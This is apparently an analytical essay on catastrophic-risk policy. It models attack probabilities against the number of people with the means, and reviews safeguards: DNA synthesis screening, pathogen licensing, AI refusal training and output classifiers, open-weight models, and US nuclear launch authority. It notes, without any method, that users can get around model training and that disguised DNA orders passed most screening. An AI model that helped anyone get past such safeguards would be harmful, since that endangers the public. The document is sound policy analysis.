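| People with the means | Average attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years | Median wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | about 690 years |
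| 1 million | 0.1 | about 10% | 63% | about 7 years |
| 100 million | 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | about 25 days |

When few people have access to mass-casualty capabilities, halving their number halves the risk. If 100 million people had access, halving that number would still leave the yearly chance of an attack above 99 per cent. Restricting access therefore does the most good before the capabilities have spread widely.

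Other writers have chosen much higher probabilities, though nobody has measured any of the numbers involved. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) supposes that 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse civilisation and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. Civilisation would then have a median remaining life of 231 years, or 23 years if there were 30,000 such biologists. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks one in a million is probably too low. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing the button, which makes disaster about 99 per cent likely within ten years. Torres's individual probability is roughly ten thousand times the one in the table, although the example concerns accidents.

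### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula falsely assumes that everyone is equally dangerous, that people act independently and that every attempt succeeds. Some of these assumptions matter more than others.

The total risk of an attack hardly depends on whether everyone is equally dangerous. Sotos shows that as long as nobody's yearly probability of attacking is above about 0.1, a person who is three times as dangerous counts as three people. If ten of a million people with the means each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year and the rest have none, the chance of at least one attack that year is 9.6 per cent. If the same risk is spread equally across the million, the chance is 9.5 per cent. The distribution matters a great deal for prevention, however, because finding and stopping the ten would remove the whole danger, while an equally shared risk gives no reason to look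 for anyone in particular.

**Independence.** People read the same news and respond to the same crises, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose these shared influences double *p* to one in five million in half of all years and reduce it to zero in the rest, leaving the average unchanged. With a million people, the chance of an attack in a given year falls from 9.5 to 9.1 per cent. With 100 million, it falls from nearly 100 per cent to 50 per cent, but the years with the higher *p* average about 20 attacks each.

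Imitation doesn't affect the wait for the first attack, but it makes a second more likely, and Bostrom expects the idea to become widely familiar once one such attack has taken place. Requiring a team usually reduces the risk. If an attack needs five people, a million individuals make only 200,000 separate teams, and each needs five willing members who will all keep quiet. But a sect that recruits believers has already overcome much of that difficulty.

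If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, *p* in effect falls by a factor of a hundred. One million people then produce a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, and 100 million produce about 10 per cent. With 100 million people there would still be about ten attempts a year, nearly all of them failures. Governments that noticed these failures would have time to react, a benefit the formula leaves out, but attackers could also learn from them.

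A fourth assumption is that the risk stays the same from year to year. Some writers have extended it to explain why humans see no sign of aliens. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) argues that every technological civilisation destroys itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Sotos's model, first published in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), leads to a similar explanation. If half of all civilisations perish in each median lifetime, only about one in 10²⁴ remains after 80 such lifetimes. But a civilisation that survived a first attack, or a near miss, would have strong reasons to change how it controlled the technology. Holding the risk constant over 80 lifetimes assumes that no civilisation ever does so effectively.

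### Amodei: ability and motive

The formula also treats *N* and *p* as independent, but the kind of person who has the means may affect how likely they are to use them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made this the centre of his argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He begins from Joy's 2000 essay, which he calls prescient though too pessimistic. Joy wrote as though small groups could already obtain the new weapons, but Amodei says that making a biological weapon still takes enormous expertise.

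Amodei argues that the need for expertise has protected people by keeping the number of capable people small and by selecting those unlikely to want mass murder. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a great deal to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training and self-control, so ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable AI system would break this correlation by guiding an ordinary person through a long technical process and helping whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps someone who knows little about computers. The loner would then be able to do what a virologist can, even though he lacks the virologist's reasons for restraint.

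An example with invented numbers separates the two effects. In a country of 100 million adults, 10,000 have the necessary skill and one adult in a million wants to carry out such an attack. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.01. If skilled people were a tenth as likely to have the motive, it would be 0.001. If everyone had the skill, it would be 100. The increase from 0.001 to 100 is a factor of 100,000, made up of a factor of 10 from losing the correlation and a factor of 10,000 from the spread of the skill. Unless the correlation is far stronger than this, the main danger in Amodei's scenario is the one that Joy and Rees described, the number of people who acquire the means.

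Many known terrorists were fairly well educated, which seems to count against a negative correlation between ability and the desire to attack. Amodei answers that if successful attacks require high ability, successful attackers will have high ability whatever the correlation in the general population. That is correct, but it also means that a list of successful attackers cannot confirm his claim. Testing it would require evidence about people who wanted to attack but could not, or about skilled people who had no desire to attack.

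Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that disturbed people might not want to carry out biological attacks even if AI made them feasible. A pathogen may well infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies that attract many violent people, and is hard to aim at a chosen victim. The work might also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. Amodei adds some support in a note on how murderers imitate one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooting became more common later, although no new technology explains the change. If imitation matters that much, people may ignore a deadlier method for a long time after it becomes available.

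Amodei replies that this would be "very flimsy protection". A loner's motives can change for any reason or none, and attackers have already used AI systems in other kinds of attacks. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Advances in biology may also allow attacks on selected groups, removing one reason to avoid pathogens. Amodei thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years and across millions of people, and he stresses that one person with an extremely rare motive would be enough.

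The point about patient terrorists is the strongest part of the reply, because half of the objection does not apply to them. The point that the motive has to appear only once is weaker. It explains why a single attack would matter so much, but gives no reason to think one is more likely.

Impatience reduces the risk without removing it. If a project takes 20 weeks and someone who starts it has an 80 per cent chance of carrying on each week, about 1 per cent of those who start would finish. A hundredfold increase in the number who start would cancel that reduction. The protection could also weaken as AI improves. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that works by itself for weeks, orders materials and directs experiments, so its user would need less patience as well as less knowledge. Patience would still matter for any physical work the person had to do.

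### How far logic alone goes

The mathematics is sound, since for any fixed individual probability above zero, a large enough number of people makes an attack nearly certain. But the number of people is limited. If all eight billion people alive had the means, and each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of using them successfully in a given year, the chance of an attack that year would be 0.8 per cent. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance, it would be above 99.9 per cent. A government cannot use the claim that "somebody, somewhere, would do it" to work out which case it faces, because the claim is equally true in both. Bostrom's assumption that the individual chance is "appreciable" has to be based on evidence about people.

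Uncertainty about that evidence also limits how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. If someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a technology of this kind will never exist and a 50 per cent chance that it will make disaster certain, they should put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent, however large the population is. That is still an enormous risk and enough to justify burdensome precautions, but it is well below the near-certainty in the last row of the table.

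The argument from numbers barely applies to heads of state, because only nine states have nuclear weapons. If each of their leaders had a one-in-ten-million chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, the combined risk would be negligible, but if each had a 1 per cent chance, it would be nearly 9 per cent a year. The risk therefore depends mainly on the individual leaders, and the record since 1945 cannot rule out a probability of that size.

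The argument does show that if the number of private individuals with the means grows a hundredfold, the risk they pose stays the same only if their average willingness to use those means, or the rate at which attempts succeed, falls a hundredfold. None of these writers gives a reason to expect willingness to fall as access spreads, and Amodei gives a reason to expect it to rise.

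## Safeguards that keep the means out of reach

Governments have little control over how many people want to commit mass murder, but they can make the means hard to obtain. Where they succeed, nobody has to judge whether a particular stranger is sane. Locking up plutonium stops a deluded person, a suicidal one and a patient sect alike. Access controls don't stop a head of state who already has the weapons, and some people will always need access. But controlling access is the most direct safeguard against the millions of private individuals who worry Rees and Bostrom.

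### Fissile material, the model case

A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Even someone who knows how to build a bomb cannot do so without this fissile material, so universities can teach nuclear physics openly while governments guard the material. Bostrom thinks the world was lucky that bombs turned out to be so hard to make, and he partly credits treaties for the small number of nuclear states.

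Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. The inspectors work much like auditors. For each site and period they calculate

missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

The difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount measured should be zero, but no measurement is exact. If a plant handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well. Their job is to catch governments that divert material to a weapons programme, while each government is responsible for protecting its own material from thieves. Insiders have had a part in every known theft, so guarding against outsiders isn't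 enough.

### Why biology and software are harder to guard

Accounting works for plutonium because plutonium cannot multiply, but microbes can, so no inventory can prove that none has gone missing. Some dangerous pathogens also occur in nature, and scientists have published the genetic sequences of others, including smallpox. Hospitals, universities and drug companies use the relevant equipment every day, and guarding all of it like plutonium would halt much of medicine.

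Software is even harder to control. Copying a program costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice a theft, and nobody can recall a program that millions of people have downloaded. Specialists in both fields have therefore looked for a chokepoint that a dangerous project would have to pass through. In biology they favour DNA manufacture, because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical genetic material.

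### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy custom DNA online from specialised companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes screening as a security check on these purchases. The company compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looks into the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. It needs both checks because a virologist may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and an unknown customer may want something harmless.

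Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that in 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not adequately vetted the purchase. Large manufacturers later agreed on common procedures through a trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and in 2010 the US government issued voluntary guidance. By 2024 the major companies commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

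Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested DNA providers' screening by ordering DNA containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Of 38 providers, 36 filled the order, a result that Amodei cites. The researchers had disguised what they were buying, so the 36 may have had screening, but it failed to stop the kind of evasion it exists to catch. The study tested only the first of several barriers, since someone who has the DNA is still a long way from having a live virus.

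**The United States.** The White House issued a stricter national policy on DNA screening on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, run every order above a short minimum length through approved screening software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST, the federal standards agency, will test the software and try to fool it.

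The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that approved software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This gap is large, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A lone attacker is also unlikely to hold a federal grant. According to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the reactions, the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who supervised the MIT study, hopes that suppliers will find it easier to screen everyone. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money for its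 new duties, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the many benchtop machines already in use are exempt.

A bill before the Senate, S. 3741, would close much of the gap by directing the Secretary of Commerce to regulate DNA sellers. Senator Cotton's office lists several large manufacturers among the bill's supporters. In California, AB 1864 became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). According to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), it requires equipment makers and DNA providers to follow a screening framework based on federal standards.

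Neither the United Kingdom nor the European Union has a binding screening law yet. The British science ministry's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, is voluntary. Under the guidance, providers should check the customer's identity on every order and, for some regulated organisms, demand proof of legal authorisation, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. British ministers were considering a law in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

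The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It would require every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027, and OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that Austrian legislators were still debating the proposal in October 2026.

### Licensing laboratories

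U.S. law restricts who may obtain and hold dangerous pathogens. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American microbiologist with white supremacist connections, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Possession itself was not a crime then, so prosecutors could convict him only of fraud. Congress responded with controls on transfers, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended them to possession.

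A US laboratory must now register before holding any pathogen or toxin on the official list of "select agents", and the FBI checks each person who will have access. The law bars several groups outright, including people who have been committed to a mental institution. In Britain, laboratories must tell the government before they keep listed pathogens, and the police can require better security.

Most countries wrote such laws for natural pathogens, and only a few have extended them to synthetic DNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites France as one of those few, although the French government has not told providers how to screen orders. Singapore controls exports of synthetic material, but its domestic law lists only natural pathogens.

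Licensing also affects only those who apply for a licence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says that authorities have found unlicensed laboratories in the United States only by accident. It adds that the Defense Department, an authorized operator, shipped live anthrax to laboratories for years. And if investigators were right about Bruce Ivins, the anthrax letters came from a man whose job gave him access to the bacteria. Licensing reduces the number of people who have to be trustworthy, but it doesn't ensure that they are.

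### Safeguards on AI systems

An AI system could help someone who wants to kill but lacks the training. Developers try to prevent this with several layers of protection, the first of which is training the model to refuse. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a set of principles that it calls a constitution. Most of the principles are general, but a few are absolute prohibitions, including one against helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

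Amodei accepts that determined users can get around any model's training. Since mid-2025, Anthropic has therefore also used classifiers, separate programs that examine the model's output and block material related to biological weapons. He reports that they have generally held up well against sophisticated attacks, and that for some models they account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running the model for users. Some, but not all, other companies also use classifiers.

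Classifiers also make mistakes. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them want help with a weapon. A classifier that blocks 99 per cent of those 100 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else would stop 99 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. That ratio would be intolerable for a court deciding whom to detain. It is more acceptable when a harmless user only goes without an answer, but the people most likely to be blocked are biologists, whose work protects everyone else from disease.

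Identity checks are a partial solution. Under trusted or managed access, a developer keeps strict limits for the general public but relaxes them for researchers whose employer and purpose it has verified. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026, will have this kind of access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Like the customer check on DNA orders, managed access will not stop a verified researcher who turns dangerous.

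None of this works well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own computers without the developer's classifier, and the developer cannot monitor the model or withdraw it. Open release lets outside researchers study the models and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. But a developer can do little about a problem it finds after release, so it has to test the model for dangerous abilities beforehand.

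ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers release more of their models openly, which makes safeguards inside the model less effective there. If open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones after a year, the safeguards on closed models delay access to those abilities by about a year. That delay is useful if governments use it to strengthen controls that do not depend on the model, such as DNA screening.

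Specialised software for designing biological molecules raises the same problem. The US government tightened its rules on high-risk biology in July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* finds that the tightened rules do not prohibit developing software that could design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation "of concern" is involved.

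### Will companies keep these safeguards voluntarily?

Amodei fears that AI companies could face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by dropping its classifiers whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if everyone drops them. Suppose each of two companies would save $100 million a year by dropping its classifiers. Each company that did so would also raise the risk of an attack, and that added risk would cost both companies $80 million each in expected lawsuits and lost business. Each company therefore gains $20 million by dropping its classifiers, whatever its rival does. If both drop them, each saves $100 million but bears $160 million in expected losses, leaving it $60 million worse off. The public would suffer nearly all of the deaths but has no say in either decision.

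The dilemma disappears with other numbers. A company might keep its classifiers running out of self-interest if an attack that its model had assisted would ruin it. Executives may also care about the deaths themselves, apart from any harm to the company. Amodei has a stake in the question, because a legal requirement would make his competitors bear a cost that Anthropic already pays.

DNA manufacturers have faced a similar temptation to skip safeguards for longer than AI companies have. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA provider's argument for binding rules published in The Scientist, says that screening costs money and delays orders, so a firm that skips it may win customers from those that don't. Most large manufacturers still kept screening for well over a decade without being legally required to, but some smaller ones did not. If AI companies behave similarly,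 the best-known ones will probably keep their safeguards, and a dangerous user will go to a company that lacks them.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for mandatory DNA screening. Their signatures are weak evidence of self-restraint by AI companies, since the cost would fall mainly on DNA manufacturers. Some manufacturers also signed, accepting a burden on themselves, although the rule would bind their cheaper rivals too.

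### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone with weapons of mass destruction. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents.

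Neither state's law requires a company to use a classifier. Under SB 53, a company that has promised one in its plan must run it, but it can remove that promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the example above, a single maximum fine would reduce the gain from breaking ranks from $20 million to $19 million, so the law has to deter companies mainly through publicity.

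The EU AI Act is stricter. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-weight models in this category are not exempt. The Act does not prescribe classifiers either, but a regulator can decide that a company's precautions are inadequate. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million, enough to outweigh the savings from dropping its classifiers.

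All three laws use computing power to identify the models that need most attention, so they can miss small, specialised biology models. They also rely heavily on what companies disclose. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Amodei has moved in the same direction. In January he wanted to start with transparency and thought that targeted rules on biological weapons might soon be justified. By June, according to The Straits Times, he was calling for mandatory testing by outsiders.

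### Costs, loopholes and false security

Scientists worry that controls will obstruct useful work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours tighter regulation, said the wording of the US government's July 2026 policy on high-risk research could make it anything from too permissive to too restrictive. Gronvall thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Their complaints are about limits on which experiments the government will fund. Screening DNA orders is less intrusive, because legitimate customers still get the DNA.

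Screening may also cost little compared with the harm it prevents. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and notes that free software has cut the cost of complying. The benefit figure depends on the likelihood of an attack, which nobody has measured, but it does not have to be high to justify screening. If screening cost the world $100 million a year and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, screening would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a pandemic by one in 100,000. Mehta and Hopkins are concerned that large firms can afford compliance more easily and might use the rules to keep out small competitors. Free tools and public standards reduce that danger.

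A more serious difficulty is that an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 that include screening by more than 80 per cent of providers and correct identification of dangerous sequences by 90 per cent. Suppose that 80 per cent of providers screen and that nine-tenths of those would catch a particular order. A provider chosen at random would then stop it 72 per cent of the time. Someone who could try five providers without consequences would succeed with probability

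1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 81%.

If the police visited would-be attackers after the first refusal, the chance of success would stay at 28 per cent. Reporting flagged orders may therefore matter as much as detecting them, and the new US policy requires such reporting. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through.

Reporting works less well across borders. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA providers are in China, which has no national screening rules, according to ChinaTalk. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that the international technical standard for screening does not oblige any country to adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins reply that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of purchases worldwide, so foreign companies that want their business would have to meet American standards. BGI, one of the largest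 Chinese providers, already says it screens. Mehta and Hopkins think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. That probably overstates the protection against a deliberate attacker, who would look for a supplier that doesn't follow those rules. American buying power is a stronger argument for including screening in talks between the US and China, as ChinaTalk proposes, than for relying on the American market.

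Finally, screening is only a partial safeguard, but a government that has passed a screening law may think it has solved the problem. Gronvall calls screening necessary but only one of many tools, because scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, also treats screening as one layer among several. Amodei says it complements safeguards on AI but does not replace them.

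Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting past each of three independent safeguards, the chance of getting past all three is 2.7 per cent. If the same skill defeats all three, the chance is still 30 per cent. DNA screening and AI classifiers are partly independent, since one checks purchases and the other checks conversations, but a trusted scientist may pass both.

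## Safeguards that stop any one person from acting alone

The two-person rule is one safeguard for weapons that somebody must be able to use. It requires at least two authorised people to take part, so that one deluded or suicidal officer cannot act alone. Almost every nuclear-armed country claims to have some version of the rule, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. In the United States, it covers the crews who launch nuclear weapons but not the president who gives the order.

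### From the president to the launch crew

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between a launch that begins when the military wakes the president because its sensors show incoming missiles, and one that begins when the president wakes the military to order a strike. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*, a history of US launch authority, that planners designed the system to respond quickly to a surprise Soviet attack. A president who wants to strike first can use the same system.

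A US president considering a nuclear strike would normally consult senior advisers first, though no law requires it. A military aide who stays close by carries the "football", a case containing attack options and communications equipment. To give the order, the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit", which proves to the Pentagon that the order is genuine. Strategic Command, which controls the long-range nuclear forces, then sends instructions to the crews of the missile silos, submarines or bombers. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Jonas and McWhorter, 2023) points out that nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

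*Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (Singh, 2018) says that at least two officers are needed to carry out a launch, but one person can order it. The officers can check each other and confirm that the order is authentic, but authentication would not block an order from a deranged president, because the order would really come from the president.

Nobody between the president and the crews has the formal job of checking whether a nuclear launch order makes sense. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) notes that even the defence secretary has no part in authorising or confirming the order, and that forces on alert could carry out a prepared plan within a few minutes. Officers must refuse an illegal order, and Pentagon lawyers check attack options against the laws of war. The Congressional Research Service finds no other legal barrier to a first strike. But an insane order can still be legal, for example an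 order to strike a remote military base during a war.

Coded locks, called permissive action links, add a second layer of protection against crews and thieves. They keep a weapon unusable until someone enters a code that the crew does not normally have. Two officers who shared a delusion could get around a two-person rule, but they would still lack the code. Dumbacher dates these locks to the 1960s, but missile submarines were slow to get an equivalent. Knight-Boyle reports that until 1997, a submarine crew that had lost contact with the government was still technically able to fire, so safety depended on how many people on board would have had to cooperate.

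None of this restrains a president, because the locks and codes exist to make sure that the forces obey presidential orders and nobody else's.

### How the decision came to rest with one person

The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a safeguard against generals using them on their own. President Truman had approved the atomic bombing of Japan in broad terms, but he did not issue the order or choose the timing. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff, George Marshall, replied that no one was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

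In 1946 Congress moved nuclear weapons from the army to a civilian commission. Two years later, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defence secretary asked President Truman to return them to the armed forces. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks then, so any officer who had a bomb could have set it off. In September 1948 the National Security Council made the president's control over nuclear use formal policy.

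Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. The agreement lapsed after the war. In 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked Truman for a written promise to consult, but got only an expression of hope and a promise to keep him informed. John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for this decision to belong to the president, and that it was his only because of history.

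President Eisenhower then delegated part of the power to the military. In 1956 he authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers because he feared that a Soviet attack would arrive before anyone could reach him. By 1959 certain commanders could respond to a major attack on their own authority if they had no time or no means to contact him. From 1957 to 1968 a standing order also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever country had attacked. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that a commander who could not reach the president might start "the thermonuclear holocaust" on his own initiative. President Johnson cut back these permissions in 1968, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992.

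These changes show the tension that specialists call the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Eisenhower's permissions made it more likely that a legitimate strike could be carried out, but they also raised the risk of unauthorized use. Locks and two-person rules reduce that risk, but they can block a legitimate order if a code goes missing or an officer fails to cooperate. Cold War planners mostly worried about a dead president or a reckless officer. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, says in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that they assumed "sane leadership at the top".

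### Who decides in other countries

Singh groups Britain, France and North Korea with the United States as countries where one leader has most of the power to decide. China, Israel, India and Pakistan have more collective systems. Russia seems to fall in between, although outsiders find it hard to tell who has authority there. Many governments give a role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff, and some have rules that automatically transfer authority if the leader is lost.

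The alternatives show that a nuclear state can involve more people in launch decisions without giving up deterrence. They are weaker evidence that group decisions would stop a deranged ruler, because their details are secret, they are untested in nuclear war, and a committee gives little protection if the ruler can dismiss its members.

### Who should give the second consent?

About 61 per cent of Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, according to a 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites. Most proposals to change it would require at least one other person to agree. The proposals differ over who that should be, what they should check, and whether their consent should be necessary when the country is already under attack.

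Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, would add two cabinet members to the launch procedure. The defence secretary would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack. Betts and Waxman worry about an impulsive president, officers who might disobey a sound order because they doubted it, and a hacker or unhinged aide who might send a false one. They argue that certification would make lawful orders more certain to go through and bad ones easier to resist.

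The defence secretary would only confirm who gave the order, which would not stop a deranged president. The attorney general's check would stop one only if the order was also illegal. Making two senior officials stop and think might still help, and one who believed the president had lost his mind could refuse to sign. But that would stretch the rule, which covers only who gave the order and whether it is legal.

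The physicist Lisbeth Gronlund offers three options in *Modify the US Policy of Sole Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a memorandum to the president. Under the first, which she recommends adopting immediately, only the president could order a nuclear attack, but the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House, would both have to agree. The second would require the agreement of two other officials instead, such as the secretaries of state and defence. The third would require a majority vote in both houses of Congress before the United States could use nuclear weapons first.

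Gronlund's first two options also cover retaliation, when the president might have about ten minutes to decide. She points out that FEMA, the federal emergency agency, already tracks everyone in the line of succession and can reach them securely, so they could join the Pentagon's briefing. MacDonald's *No President Should Have the Unchecked Authority to Start a Nuclear War* (2021) describes a similar plan and specifies that an official could veto the order because it was illegal, because the president was mentally unfit to give it, or because nuclear war was unwise.

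In *Nuclear Launch Authority*, Jonas and McWhorter (2021) prefer to keep the decision inside the executive branch. Under their plan, the president, the vice president and the defence secretary would all have to consent to the first use of nuclear weapons, but the president alone could still order retaliation. They reject including the Speaker, because he or she often belongs to a different party from the president and might bargain over the vote. They also leave out the attorney general, who has no day-to-day role in military affairs, and have the defence secretary take advice from military lawyers.

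The choice among these officials depends partly on how independent they are of the president, who can dismiss the defence secretary and the attorney general but not the vice president or the Speaker. The Speaker is the least likely of the four to approve a bad order out of loyalty, but for the same reason is also the most likely to block a good one.

A weaker proposal would require the president to consult others but not to get their consent. In the Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), former White House officials Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake respond to President Trump's threats against Iran that April by suggesting that a president should consult senior cabinet members and legislators when time permits. They also suggest that Congress should require at least consultation with its leaders before first use. Jonas and McWhorter reply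 that such conversations would probably happen anyway and would not bind the president. A conversation could still sober up or calm an impaired leader, but it would not stop one who had already decided to launch.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has considered the problem for decades without acting on it. In 1972 the Senate voted 68 to 10 against Senator William Fulbright's proposal to require congressional approval for the first use of nuclear weapons. The best-known current bill is the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which Senator Ed Markey introduced as S. 192 and Representative Ted Lieu as H.R. 669. It would ban spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

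Blair worried that an earlier version would let a president turn to nuclear weapons years after war had been declared. Requiring express authorisation partly meets this objection, but Congress could still grant that authority in the first week of a war to a president who became deranged in the third year.

*The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, which Representative Scott Peters introduced as H.R. 3564, is closer to Betts and Waxman's plan. No more than seven days before the strike, the defence secretary would have to certify to the leaders of both parties in Congress that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The leaders would have no vote. The requirement would not apply in a declared war, after a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally, or when warning systems had detected an incoming missile.

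None of these bills has come near a vote. Markey and Lieu's 2017 version had 81 co-sponsors in the House, including one Republican. The current version had 26 in early 2026 and had received no hearing, according to Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. The House bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. Any bill that isn't law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

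### What a second person changes

Suppose that the chance of a leader giving a deranged order during a term is 1 in 1,000, and that a second official would wrongly approve such an order 1 time in 20. The chance that the order goes ahead is then

1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000.

A third person with the same error rate, as in Gronlund's first option, would reduce it to 1 in 400,000.

Requiring several people to consent also lets any one of them block a valid order. If each person fails to consent 2 per cent of the time, through panic, bad judgement or a lost code, a valid order fails 2 per cent of the time when one person must consent, about 4 per cent when two must and about 6 per cent when three must.

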